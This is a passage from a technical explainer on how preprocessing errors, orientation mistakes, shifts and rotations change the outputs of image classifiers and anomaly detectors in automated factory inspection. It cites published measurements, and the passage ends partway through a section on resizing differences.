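# Robustness of image classifiers to orientation errors and preprocessing changes in deployed inspection

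## What happens to an image between the camera and the pass or fail decision?

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to judge whether a manufactured part is good enough to ship. A camera photographs each part on the line, a program turns the photograph into a class or a number, and a controller passes or rejects the part based on that output. In many factories the program is now a neural network, which learns from example images instead of following rules written by an engineer. Because the network relies only on pixels, its output can change when a picture is turned, shifted, cropped or coloured differently from the training pictures, even if the part is the same. The factory may then scrap a good part or ship a defective one.

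*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes one example, a Bosch station in India that inspects the steel needles of car fuel injectors in series production. A servo motor turns each needle through a full circle, stopping every 20 degrees. At each of the 18 stops, one camera photographs the seat (the end that seals the injector) and another photographs the shaft. A network classifies the shaft pictures as *Rotation OK* or *Rotation Bad*, which covers needles that are bent or out of rotational alignment.

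### From the sensor to the network's input

The shaft camera delivers a frame of 1280 × 1024 pixels. In a colour frame, each pixel typically holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Preprocessing is everything the software does to those numbers before the network receives them: decoding, orienting, colour conversion, cropping, resizing and number scaling.

Decoding turns a compressed file, such as a JPEG, back into a grid of pixels. Many cameras write an EXIF orientation tag in the file to record which way up the picture belongs, and decoders handle this tag differently. In MMCV, an open-source vision library, the cv2 and Pillow decoders rotate the image to match the tag by default, while turbojpeg and tifffile always ignore it. An engineer who swaps decoders to gain speed can therefore rotate every tagged picture by 90 degrees without changing the model.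 Industrial cameras that stream raw frames usually write no tag, so the orientation depends on the camera's mounting and mirror setting.

The next step sets the order of the colours. OpenCV, a widely used image library, reads colour files as blue, green, red by default, with a separate setting for red, green, blue (RGB). Krishnaraj and Chopade convert their shaft images to RGB. Without that conversion, a system that reads files in OpenCV's default order would swap red and blue. The swap barely changes bare grey steel, where the three values are nearly equal, but it turns a brown rust stain blue, so the mistake can go unnoticed until a stained part is inspected.

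The frame is still far too large for the network, so the Bosch software resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. This shrinks the width by a factor of 5.7 and the height by 4.6, so the needle looks slightly squashed and a mark 10 pixels wide becomes less than 2 pixels wide. PyTorch, the software framework in which many of these models run, documents a different method for ResNet-50, a common network. This method shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 × 224. On the Bosch frame, it would keep the needle's proportions but discard 30% of the width and an eighth of the height, along with any defect there. Both methods produce an array of the same size, so the network will run on either.

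The last step is to scale the pixel values. PyTorch's recipe converts each value to the range 0 to 1, subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation (0.485 and 0.229 for red). A red value of 128 becomes 0.502 and then about 0.07. If the programmer forgets to convert the values to the range 0 to 1, the same pixel enters the network as roughly 557.

Image classifiers share no universal convention for pixel range or channel order. Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) point out in *ML-EXRAY*, a paper on debugging models after deployment, that the standard MobileNet takes RGB values between −1 and 1, VGG takes blue-green-red images, and DenseNet takes values between 0 and 1. Feeding one network the input meant for another raises no error message. If a network expects values from −1 to 1 and the software supplies 0 to 1, black becomes mid-grey and the picture looks washed out.

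Some changes come from below the application. In *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models*, Muthu (2026), an engineer at the industrial-computer maker Advantech, lists a colour-space mismatch, a new exposure policy and a hidden resize among the things that alter a model's input while the application code stays the same.

### Inside the network

Most of these networks are convolutional. A convolutional network is a stack of layers built from filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products.

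A 3 × 3 filter might have weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over an even patch of steel, the weighted sum of the pixels is zero. Over the edge of the needle, with pixel values of 50 on the left and 200 on the right, it is 3 × (200 − 50) = 450. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges with dark on the left and bright on the right. The grid of its responses over the whole image is called a feature map. A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, and training sets their weights.

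Stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. A stride of 2 turns an image 224 pixels wide into a feature map about 112 wide. Pooling also shrinks the map by replacing each small neighbourhood with one value; max pooling over 2 × 2 positions keeps the largest of the four. The next layer's filters run over these smaller maps instead of the original pixels, so deeper layers can combine edges into corners and arcs, and then into whole shapes. A classifier's last layer turns the result into one number per class, and the class with the highest number becomes the label.

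Krishnaraj and Chopade started with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They froze most of its layers and retrained only the last block and a new two-class output. They preprocess pictures of steel needles with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation because the frozen filters have weights suited to the range of values this produces.

The software rejects the needle as NOK ("not OK") if at least three of the 18 shaft frames are classified as *Rotation Bad*. If fewer are, the decision depends on the seat images. This rule tolerates a stray reflection in one or two frames, but it does not protect against a preprocessing mistake, because the same code processes all 18.

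### Two kinds of inspection model

The shaft network is a classifier that engineers trained on 5,983 images labelled good and 363 labelled bad. Many factories cannot collect that many defects, or do not know in advance which defects will turn up. They can instead use an anomaly detector, which engineers train mainly on images of good parts and which scores how unusual a new image is. Zou, Jeong and colleagues (2022) call the classifier approach two-class and the anomaly detector approach one-class in *SPot-the-Difference Self-Supervised Pre-training for Anomaly Detection and Segmentation*. They note that commercial inspection services commonly use the two-class approach where defect images exist.

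*Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Schönfeld, Meert and Blockeel, 2025) describes a typical detector. It runs the image through the early layers of a network with ImageNet weights. For each small region, it collects the values of all the feature maps at that spot into one vector, the region's patch features, and measures how far this vector lies from those of good training images. The largest of these distances is the image's anomaly score.

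To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold above which the system labels the part anomalous. Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues (2021), in *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset*, prefer to set it from good images alone, because a handful of known defects may not represent the unknown ones. They hold back some good images from training and set the threshold at, for instance, the highest score among them or the value that 99% of their scores stay below.

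A pass or fail threshold is specific to the images used to set it. For medical vials, *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026) reports a separate threshold for each of four regions of the vial, because pixel values differ between regions. The highest threshold is three times the lowest.

A classifier assigns every image to one of its two classes, even when the needle is upside down. A detector instead scores how far an image is from good images, so a problem with the image can raise the score just as a defect in the steel can.

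### Turned images, turned parts and other changes

Three terms cover the ways in which the picture can go wrong while the part is fine.

- **Orientation error:** the image reaches the model turned or mirrored relative to the training images. After a software update, say, the needle's tip appears at the opposite end of the frame.
- **Preprocessing mismatch:** any difference between the preprocessing in training and that in operation. The training code squashed the whole frame into a square, and the code on the line cuts out the centre.
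- **Capture shift:** a change in how the camera takes the images after training. A technician bumps the shaft camera, and the needle now fills more of the frame.

The terms overlap because an orientation error can come from a preprocessing mismatch, such as a decoder that ignores the EXIF tag, or from a capture shift, such as a camera remounted upside down. The repair depends on the cause. Software can often undo a mismatch exactly, but fixing the effect of a bumped camera requires realigning it or training the classifier on new images.

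Laboratory tests try to exclude capture shift by holding imaging conditions constant, which a production line has to do for years. For example, *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (2026) used one camera fixed above the panel under inspection and a single light at a single level, so that differences between images would come from the panel and not from the scene.

If the shaft image is rotated by a few degrees, a straight needle appears slanted. A needle that really is slanted can produce much the same image, and that needle may deserve rejection. Krishnaraj and Chopade therefore left rotations and other geometric changes out of the altered copies they added to the training images, to preserve the part's fixed mechanical axis.

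For other parts, mirroring matters but rotation doesn't. Bergmann and colleagues photographed metal nuts at random rotations and counted them as good, but labelled a nut lying the wrong way up as a "flip" defect. *Quality-Aware Language-Conditioned Local Auto-Regressive Anomaly Synthesis and Detection* (2025) describes the good nut as having four lobes that curve outward clockwise, and *DefectFill* (2025) treats the direction of the flipped teeth as the defect's defining feature. Mirroring an image of a good nut would make its lobes curve anticlockwise, so it would resemble a flipped one.

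### Counting the mistakes

An inspection system can make two kinds of mistakes. The false alarm rate, which Krishnaraj and Chopade call the false reject rate, is the share of good parts that the system labels anomalous. If 1,000 good needles go through the station and it rejects 20, the rate is 2%. A missed defect is a defective part that the system passes. If 50 defective needles go through and the station catches 47, it misses three, or 6%. Recall is the share of defective parts it catches, here 94%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

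Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of defects caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random defective part scores higher than a random good one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Suppose three good needles score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and two defective ones score 0.4 and 0.9. The defective needle scores higher in five of the six possible defective-good pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

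AUROC can miss the effect of an image change because it depends only on how the scores rank. If a dimmer lamp adds 0.6 to every score in the example, the ranking stays the same and the AUROC is still 83%, but with the threshold at 0.6 the station now rejects all three good needles, where before it rejected none.

Zou and colleagues add that AUROC can make a model look better than it is when defects are rare. With 10,000 good parts and 10 defective ones, even a 1% false alarm rate puts 100 good parts in the reject bin with at most 10 defective ones.

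### The test collections

Most published measurements use a few public image sets. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a version of ImageNet that sorts photographs from Flickr and other search engines into 1,000 object categories, with 1,431,167 images in the 2012 edition. MVTec AD, which Bergmann and colleagues built at the machine-vision company MVTec, has 5,354 industrial images of ten kinds of object and five textures, and its training part contains only good examples. VisA, from Zou and colleagues, has 10,821 images of 12 objects, from circuit boards to cashews, some neatly aligned and others scattered in varying positions. MVTec LOCO, also from MVTec, has 3,644 images in five categories and includes logical anomalies, such as a missing component or a correct one in the wrong place, as well as scratches and dents.

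Bergmann and colleagues took the MVTec AD images under tightly controlled lighting, although they deliberately varied it for some objects. Researchers who want to study larger lighting changes with that dataset have to alter the images artificially. For the later MVTec AD 2 dataset, MVTec photographed the test parts under various lighting conditions, some of which may be absent from the training images.

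## Why does a convolutional network change its answer when an image is shifted or turned?

A convolutional filter has the same weights at every position in the image. If a needle moves three pixels to the right, the filter gives the same responses as before, three pixels further right. This property is called equivariance and is written f(S(x)) = S(f(x)), where x is the image, S is a shift and f is the filter. A classifier g needs invariance, g(S(x)) = g(x), because it should give the same answer for a needle wherever the needle lies in the frame.

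Many networks, including ResNet-50, end by averaging each feature map into one number, which should turn equivariance into invariance. A shift moves the values around the map but doesn't change their average, so the label should stay the same. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) prove that this works for any image, even one unlike everything in the training set, as long as no layer skips pixels. They also trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. Shifts never changed its answers, and its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of a version that skipped pixels.

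That design requires too much computation for large images, so practical networks shrink their feature maps by pooling or with a stride of 2. The proof does not apply to these networks.

### What skipping pixels does

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, demonstrates the problem with a row of eight pixels. Max pooling splits the row into pairs and keeps the larger value in each. In the table, pixels shifted off one end of the row re-enter at the other.

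| Input | Eight pixels | After pooling | Average after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0.5 |
| Shifted by one | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| Shifted by two | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 0.5 |

Shifting the input by one pixel turns the pooled row from stripes into a uniform row and doubles its average, so averaging at the end of the network no longer removes the effect of the shift. A two-pixel shift only moves the pooled row by one place, so averaging still removes its effect.

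Zhang splits max pooling into two operations. The first takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping pairs, which gives 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1. This longer row still shifts with the input. The second operation keeps only every second value, and this is where the match is lost. Pooling keeps 0,1,0,1 before the shift and the other four values, which are all 1, after it. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives another example with a steadily rising row, 0,1,2,3 and so on. Pooling gives 1,3,5 before a one-pixel shift and 2,4,6 after it, and neither is a shifted copy of the other. Average pooling and strided convolution fail for the same reason.

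Each further halving of the resolution doubles the smallest shift that the network can follow exactly. Zhang measured this inside VGG, a network with five pooling steps. Before the first pooling step, every feature map moved exactly with the image. After it, the maps did so only when the image shifted by a multiple of two pixels, then four after the second step, and so on up to 32 after the fifth. Across horizontal and vertical shifts combined, the network can therefore follow only one in 1,024 exactly. Azulay and Weiss put the figure at one in 3,600 for InceptionResNetV2, a deeper network.

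The pattern also appears in accuracy. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tested small networks on shifted handwritten digits. The networks pooled over 2, 3 or 4 pixels, and accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling size and dipped in between.

### Aliasing

Engineers call this distortion aliasing. By the sampling theorem, capturing a pattern requires at least two samples per cycle of its finest detail. The row 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1 is the sum of a constant 0.75, a wave that repeats every four pixels, and a ripple that alternates between −0.25 and +0.25 and so repeats every two pixels. Keeping every second pixel leaves only one sample per cycle of the ripple. Those samples are all −0.25 or all +0.25, depending on where the sampling starts, so the ripple becomes a constant that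 lowers the average to 0.5 or raises it to 1, the two averages in the table.

*Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) describes aliasing in general as different frequencies overlapping after downsampling, and notes that a strided convolution is a convolution followed by downsampling. Aliasing can therefore occur at several places in most networks.

Azulay and Weiss also prove that skipping is harmless if a feature map r has no detail too fine for the sampling. The skipped values can then be computed from the kept ones: r(x) = Σ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ), where the xᵢ are the kept positions and B is a fixed interpolation curve. The sum of r over all positions is therefore a constant times the sum of the kept values, so shifting the image does not change the final average. The standard way to meet this condition is to blur before skipping, and Zhang built such a blur into the pooling layers.

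The blur helps only partly, because networks contain nonlinear steps that create new fine detail. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a single bright pixel becomes 0,4,4,0 after blurring and skipping, or 1,6,1,0 if it started one pixel over. Both rows sum to 8, but if the next step sets everything below 5 to zero, the first row becomes 0,0,0,0 and the second becomes 0,6,0,0.

Cameras also move by fractions of a pixel. According to *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), a layer that handles whole-pixel shifts correctly also handles fractional ones only if it doesn't alias.

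### Borders and padding

Wrap-around shifts simplify the mathematics, but when a camera is bumped, the image loses a strip of the scene at one edge and gains a new strip at the other. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this more realistic kind of shift on AFC, a network whose design guarantees the same answer under wrap-around shifts. A shift of one pixel, in whichever direction did most harm, still changed the network's label on 2.7% of the test images.

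Convolution can also produce false edges at the border of the image. A 3 × 3 filter centred on a border pixel extends past the image, and software usually fills the missing values with zeros. On plain steel with a pixel value of 150, the vertical-edge filter from the previous section (−1 on the left, 1 on the right) should give zero. At the left border it gives 3 × (150 − 0) = 450, as strong as its response to the real edge of the needle. This false edge stays at the border when the part moves, so a scratch near the border produces different features from the same scratch in the centre.

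Some networks, such as VGG-16, depend on position even more directly because their final layers have a separate weight for each place in the feature map. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues shifted ImageNet pictures by up to 50 pixels, VGG-16 lost an average of 9 percentage points of accuracy compared with centred pictures. A version that averaged its feature maps instead of using position-specific weights lost 5 points.

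### Why turning is different

Shifting an image can change a convolutional network's answer only because the network skips pixels and the image has borders. Rotation can change the answer even without these effects, because standard convolution is not equivariant to rotation.

The vertical-edge filter responds with 450 to a needle that is dark on the left and bright on the right. If the image turns by 90 degrees, the edge becomes horizontal, the filter's left and right columns cover the same values, and the response is zero. Turning the image upside down or mirroring it left to right puts the bright side on the left, and the response is −450. Most networks then replace negative numbers with zero, so this response also becomes zero. The response falls gradually as the image turns. Over a smooth ramp of brightness, it follows the cosine of the angle, with 87% left at 30 degrees and 50% at 60.

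Another filter may respond to horizontal edges, so the edge may turn up in that filter's map instead. But the next layer's weights combine particular maps at particular offsets. A corner filter that expects a vertical edge below a horizontal one now receives the two swapped and in the wrong places. In effect, turning the image is the same as leaving it alone and turning every filter in the network the other way, and training fitted those filters to unturned pictures. (Rotation-equivariant networks avoid this by tying the weights of turned filters together.)

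Rotating an image by other angles adds two smaller problems. The software has to interpolate between pixels, and the corners of the image leave the frame, creating gaps that the software has to fill.

A network can still learn to handle turned objects if its training pictures show objects at all angles, but most collections don't. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and SAM, a model that outlines objects, both make errors on unusual views. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) attribute these errors partly to the upright photographs common on the internet, which they call photographer's bias. Pictures from inspection stations show an even narrower range of angles. The needles in the Bosch training pictures, for example, all lie along one axis.

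### How often one pixel changes the label

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained networks, including VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, by shifting or enlarging each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel and counting how often the label changed. In the figures they list, moving the crop by one pixel, which resembles how the networks were trained, changed the label for 5% to 14% of pictures. When they shrank the picture to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the label changed for 11% to 29%. Labels also changed when they enlarged the small picture by one pixel or filled the background with something smoother than black.

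The often-repeated figure of 30% applies to pictures much smaller than the networks' input size. When the pasted picture was close to full size, the label changed about 10% of the time. Azulay and Weiss attribute the difference to training with random crops, which made the networks tolerate shifts only in pictures similar to the training set. To test this, they scored each picture by its similarity to its ten nearest training pictures. The label almost never changed for the pictures with the highest similarity, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for those with the lowest.

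If the same holds on a production line, the network should be steady when one fixed camera photographs one part, because the pictures closely resemble each other. If the camera moves closer or further away, the pictures become less typical, and the network's tolerance for small shifts would weaken along with the rest of its performance.

Shifman and Weiss repeated the exercise in 2024 with newer models and defined two measures. Consistency is the probability that a random allowed shift leaves an image's predicted label unchanged, averaged over images. Worst-case robustness, which they call adversarial robustness, is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under every allowed shift. Suppose each of 100 images has eight possible shifts, and ten of the images change label under exactly one of them. Consistency is then 790 out of 800, or 98.75%, while worst-case robustness is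 90%.

One test moved a 224 × 224 window within a 256 × 256 picture, using 1,000 pictures in which the object stayed visible throughout. ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network. Open-CLIP and DINOv2 are large models trained on enormous collections of pictures.

| Share of labels unchanged (%) | Random shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 1 pixel | Random shift, up to 9 pixels | Worst shift, up to 9 pixels |
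|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 91.6 | 69.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 85.7 |
| Open-CLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 90.5 | 65.3 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 95.9 | 84.2 |

The abstract of *Lost in Translation* reports, more alarmingly, that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the model's features for about 40% of images. To measure this, Shifman and Weiss used each model's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, then checked whether any one-pixel shift changed the match. With DINOv2, the match changed for 38% of images, while the label changed for under 7%. The stricter test is still relevant to inspection because anomaly detectors compare features and never produce an object label.

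### Turning and shifting together

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested networks on images turned by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to roughly 10% of the image. The first test applied one random combination of turn and shift to each image. The second tried all 775 combinations from a grid of 31 angles and 25 positions, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 scored 76.0% on unaltered images, 63.4% on the random test and 31.4% on the grid test. On CIFAR-10, another network scored 92.6%, 60.9% and 2.8% respectively.

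Turning images reduced accuracy more than shifting them. Random turns alone lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy to 67.9%, and random shifts alone lowered it to 73.2%. Lost picture content doesn't explain these drops. Accuracy under random changes was even lower, at 46.6%, when Engstrom and colleagues added a black margin to keep the whole picture in the frame and trained the network on pictures with that margin.

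The angles at which a network misclassified an image also did not form one continuous range. The network could be right at two angles and wrong at one between them, so an engineer cannot show that it is right throughout a range by testing only the two ends.

Engstrom and colleagues then tried to fix the problem through training. One approach added random turns and shifts to the training pictures. Another made ten random versions of each picture and trained on the one the network classified worst, which made training take about six times as long.

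| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Unaltered | Random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| Random turns and shifts added | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten versions | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

Training with random changes raised accuracy by five points on randomly changed pictures but lowered it by ten on normal ones, which makes it a poor choice for a station where nearly every picture is normal. Training on the worst of ten random changes avoided that drop. Adding a vote, in which the network labels several randomly turned and shifted copies and the most common label wins, raised worst-case accuracy to 56.5%, with 74.9% on normal pictures.

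Training on rotated images can lower accuracy on upright images by less than ten points. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) reports a drop from 88.0% to 86.5% when VMamba, a model that reads an image as a sequence of small patches, was trained on images rotated through the full 360 degrees. Even after this training, its accuracy varied between 85.0% and 86.5% across the four right-angle orientations.

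### Are newer models steadier?

Most of the networks in the 2017 and 2018 studies are about a decade old, and many current vision models are transformers. These do not escape the problems of convolution. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and compares the patches with one another. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) points out that cutting an image into patches of that size is the same operation as a convolution with a stride of 16. Most transformers also add a code for each patch's position, so the same patch produces different numbers in a different place. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) notes that these codes also hinder equivariance to rotation.

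Michaeli and Soudry tested XCiT-Small, a transformer with some convolutional layers and 82.0% accuracy on ImageNet. A random wrap-around shift left its predicted label unchanged 91.4% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70.9% when they counted only images it classified correctly under every shift of up to six pixels. These figures are no better than those of the older convolutional networks, although the tests differ too much for a close comparison.

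For moderate turns, the news is better. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) reports ImageNet accuracy for three widely used models under random turns:

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Upright | Within 30 degrees | Within 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 81.7 | 77.3 | 72.7 |
| DINOv2 (a transformer) | 84.3 | 82.8 | 80.4 |

ResNet-50 lost 2.8 points for rotations within 30 degrees here, compared with 8.1 points for the same basic design in the 2017 study. The comparison is rough because the training differed and the corners may have been treated differently too. Still, it suggests that the 2017 figures overstate the effect of a small tilt on a well-trained network today.

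Larger turns remain a serious problem even for DINOv2. *What DINO saw* (2026) used the model's features to label the regions of each photograph and scored how well they overlapped the correct regions, with 1 being a perfect match. The score was 0.762 for normal photographs and 0.760 after a wrap-around shift, but it fell to 0.476 for upside-down photographs and 0.456 after a 90-degree turn.

The features also change with the angle. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) used a linear classifier to identify the angle between a written character and a turned copy, choosing from nine options based on a model's features for the two images. The classifier was right 93% of the time with DINOv2 and 83% with CLIP, against 11% by chance. If the features were invariant, they would have been identical for both images and the classifier could only have guessed.

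### Does the worst case matter on a factory floor?

In the ImageNet test by Engstrom and colleagues, random shifts and rotations lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, while the worst of 775 combinations for each image lowered it by 45. For parts that land slightly differently each time, the random figure is the better guide to the expected number of mistakes, because nobody in a factory searches for the position that fools the network.

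It is also the better guide to a bumped camera, because a bump moves every picture by the same amount, whereas a worst-case search picks the most harmful shift for each picture separately. The VGG-16 test by Alabau-Bosque and colleagues is closer to this situation, because they measured accuracy separately at each offset. The average loss was 9 points, with a standard deviation of 5 across offsets, so an unlucky offset lowers accuracy noticeably more than a lucky one, but by far less than 45 points.

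The failures are also concentrated in a minority of pictures. In the test by Shifman and Weiss, a random one-pixel shift changed ResNet50's label 5.5% of the time. If the eight possible one-pixel shifts acted independently, about 36% of pictures would change label under at least one of them, but only 13.5% did. Most pictures keep their label under all eight shifts, while a few that lie close to the boundary between two classes change easily. These rates don't carry over directly to a pass-or-fail inspection of parts, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some of them near-identical dog breeds.

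Worst-case figures matter when a station photographs the same part repeatedly. Engstrom and colleagues tried just ten random turns and shifts of each ImageNet picture and found at least one wrong answer for 52% of the pictures. A station that takes many pictures of each part and rejects it for any single bad one is unintentionally running a similar search. The Bosch station's rule of three bad frames gives it some protection. When an operator puts a rejected part back through the machine, its position also changes slightly, so a borderline part may pass the second time only because it landed a pixel to the left.

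## How much do preprocessing mistakes and small software differences cost?

Images in a working system get turned or distorted by accident. A programmer forgets a step, or swaps one library for another that does nearly the same job, and the network receives different pixels. On general photographs, preprocessing mistakes have lowered classifiers' accuracy by up to 39 percentage points. Switching between two correct libraries typically lowers it by one or two points, and sometimes not at all.

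### The orientation tag

An image sensor reads out its pixels in the same order however the photographer holds the camera. Many cameras therefore save portrait shots sideways and use the EXIF orientation tag to record how software should correct them for display. The tag is a number from 1 to 8, each standing for a different correction, and four of the eight corrections include mirroring.

| Turn needed | Tag without mirroring | Tag with mirroring (left to right, before the turn) |
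|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| 90 degrees clockwise | 6 | 7 |
| 180 degrees | 3 | 4 |
| 90 degrees anticlockwise | 8 | 5 |

Mirrored orientation tags are rare because turning a camera doesn't mirror the scene. But ignoring one would matter a great deal for a part like the MVTec AD metal nut, because the mirror image of a good nut looks like a defect.

Pillow, a common Python image library, loads an image's pixels as stored, and the programmer has to call a second function to apply the orientation tag. MMCV's Pillow decoder makes that call, so it returns an upright picture where a Pillow script without the call returns a sideways one.

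Editing software can also cause orientation errors. *Why my photos look sideways or upside down?* (2017) describes programs that delete the orientation tag when they save a picture, and others that keep the old tag after a user has turned the picture by hand. The next program to apply that old tag then turns an upright picture sideways.

These faults persist in current research code. In *Which Way Is Up?*, Shi and Gong (2026) checked the official image loaders of five models that reconstruct 3D scenes from sets of photographs, and four ignored the orientation tag. Reading the tag doesn't always help, because it can be wrong. In ETH3D, a standard test collection, 34 photographs lie sideways, but the camera's original files tag them all as upright. When three of twelve photographs were turned sideways, the accuracy of the estimated camera positions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 to 0.36,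 depending on the model.

Such a fault can go unnoticed for a long time, as it did in a project on AI image editors, *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (Hill, 2026). Hill made subtly altered copies of 100 photographs and tested whether a score could separate them from copies that were only mildly recompressed or resized. The score compared the DINOv2 features of each copy with those of the original. The script that made the altered copies opened the photographs with Pillow and never applied the EXIF orientation tag, but later tools applied it to the originals. For 28 of the 100 photographs, the test therefore compared a sideways copy with an upright original. Twenty-seven of these had tag value 6, and one had tag value 5, which also involves mirroring.

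Hill fixed the loading code, remade the 28 copies and ran the test again.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all 100 photographs | 99.98% | 100% |
| AUROC, the 28 affected | 99.87% | 100% |
| Altered copies caught with no false alarms, all 100 | 99% | 100% |
| Altered copies caught with no false alarms, the 28 affected | 96.4% | 100% |

The other 72 photographs scored exactly the same in both runs. A fault in more than a quarter of the images changed the overall AUROC by only 0.02 points, so someone monitoring that number would not have noticed it. The test was easy, with scores close to perfect in both runs.

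The same fault did more damage elsewhere in the project, where it led Hill to withdraw two experiments based on the same photograph. In one, Hill had asked Google's Gemini 15 times to reproduce the photograph exactly. Four of the results appeared to have inverted brightness because Gemini had turned the sideways picture upright and the analysis had compared it with a reference that was still sideways. Code review and unit tests missed the error, and Hill found it only by looking at the pictures while preparing a figure.

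Factories are most exposed to this fault where staff photograph parts with phones or tablets instead of fixed industrial cameras.

### One wrong step at a time

Qiu and colleagues measured several common preprocessing mistakes separately, running six ImageNet classifiers, including MobileNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121, on Android phones. The baseline used the same preprocessing as each network's training, and they introduced one mistake per test. In *MLModelScope*, a platform for comparing models, Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2020) ran similar tests on six networks on servers. Both teams used ImageNet photographs.

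| Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Qiu and colleagues | Dakkak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3 | not tested |
| Missing centre crop | not tested | 0.1–2.0 |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19 | 11–14 |
| Wrong number range | up to 20 | not tested |
| Image turned by 90 degrees | 21–39 | not tested |

The rotation did the most harm, even though most of the networks, as Qiu and colleagues note, had trained on images with alterations such as random rotations and flips.

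A wrong number range lowers accuracy so much because it changes every response in the first layer. If pixel values are scaled to 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, the picture looks washed out and every difference between neighbouring pixels is half as large as it should be. The vertical-edge filter from the first section would respond half as strongly to the needle's edge. Filters whose weights don't add up to zero also pick up a constant offset. The later layers then receive values outside the range they received in training.

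The two teams found reasonably similar losses from swapped colours. The loss is probably smaller for images of bare grey steel than for ImageNet, because the swap barely changes them. It could be larger than on ImageNet for a product that inspectors judge by colour, such as a printed label or a wire harness.

Dakkak and colleagues report inconsistent figures for the missing crop. They write that leaving it out lowers accuracy by 1.45 to 7.5 points, but the accuracies they list for the six networks show drops of only 0.14 points for Inception-v3 to 2.01 for MobileNet. The smaller figures are more plausible. The crop keeps the middle 87.5% of the picture in each direction, so leaving it out makes the object appear only an eighth smaller and keeps all of it in the picture.

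Some preprocessing mistakes barely affect accuracy. Dakkak and colleagues also changed the order in which the software converts pixel values to decimals and scales them, and accuracy changed by at most 0.02 points.

### Why two correct programs give different pixels

A JPEG file stores brightness (Y) and two colour differences (Cb and Cr) rather than red, green and blue values. The encoder cuts these into small blocks and rewrites each block as a sum of waves. A decoder adds up the waves and converts the result to RGB. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (Li, Dakkak and colleagues, 2019) points out that the JPEG standard doesn't require every decoder to produce identical values. Programmers can therefore trade a little precision for speed.

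Even the constants for converting colours differ: Pillow computes red as Y + 1.402 × (Cr − 128), and OpenCV uses 1.403. For a pixel with Y = 100 and Cr = 174, the results are 164.49 and 164.54, which round to 164 and 165. That difference is tiny, but larger ones can come from faster approximations of the wave sum and from formats that store one colour sample for every four pixels, which make the decoder fill in the missing colours.

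Resizing can differ between programs in more ways. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) breaks the usual method into four steps. The software works out where each new pixel falls in the old image, collects the old pixels around that point, gives each one a weight and adds up the weighted values. Two programs that both use "bilinear" weights can still collect different numbers of old pixels.

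If software shrinks a row of pixels by a factor of four, with each new pixel centred on the group of four it replaces, plain bilinear resizing averages the middle two pixels of each group and ignores the outer two. A scratch one pixel wide and 160 levels brighter than the surrounding steel then makes the new pixel 80 levels brighter if it falls on either middle pixel, but does not appear in the resized row if it falls on an outer one.

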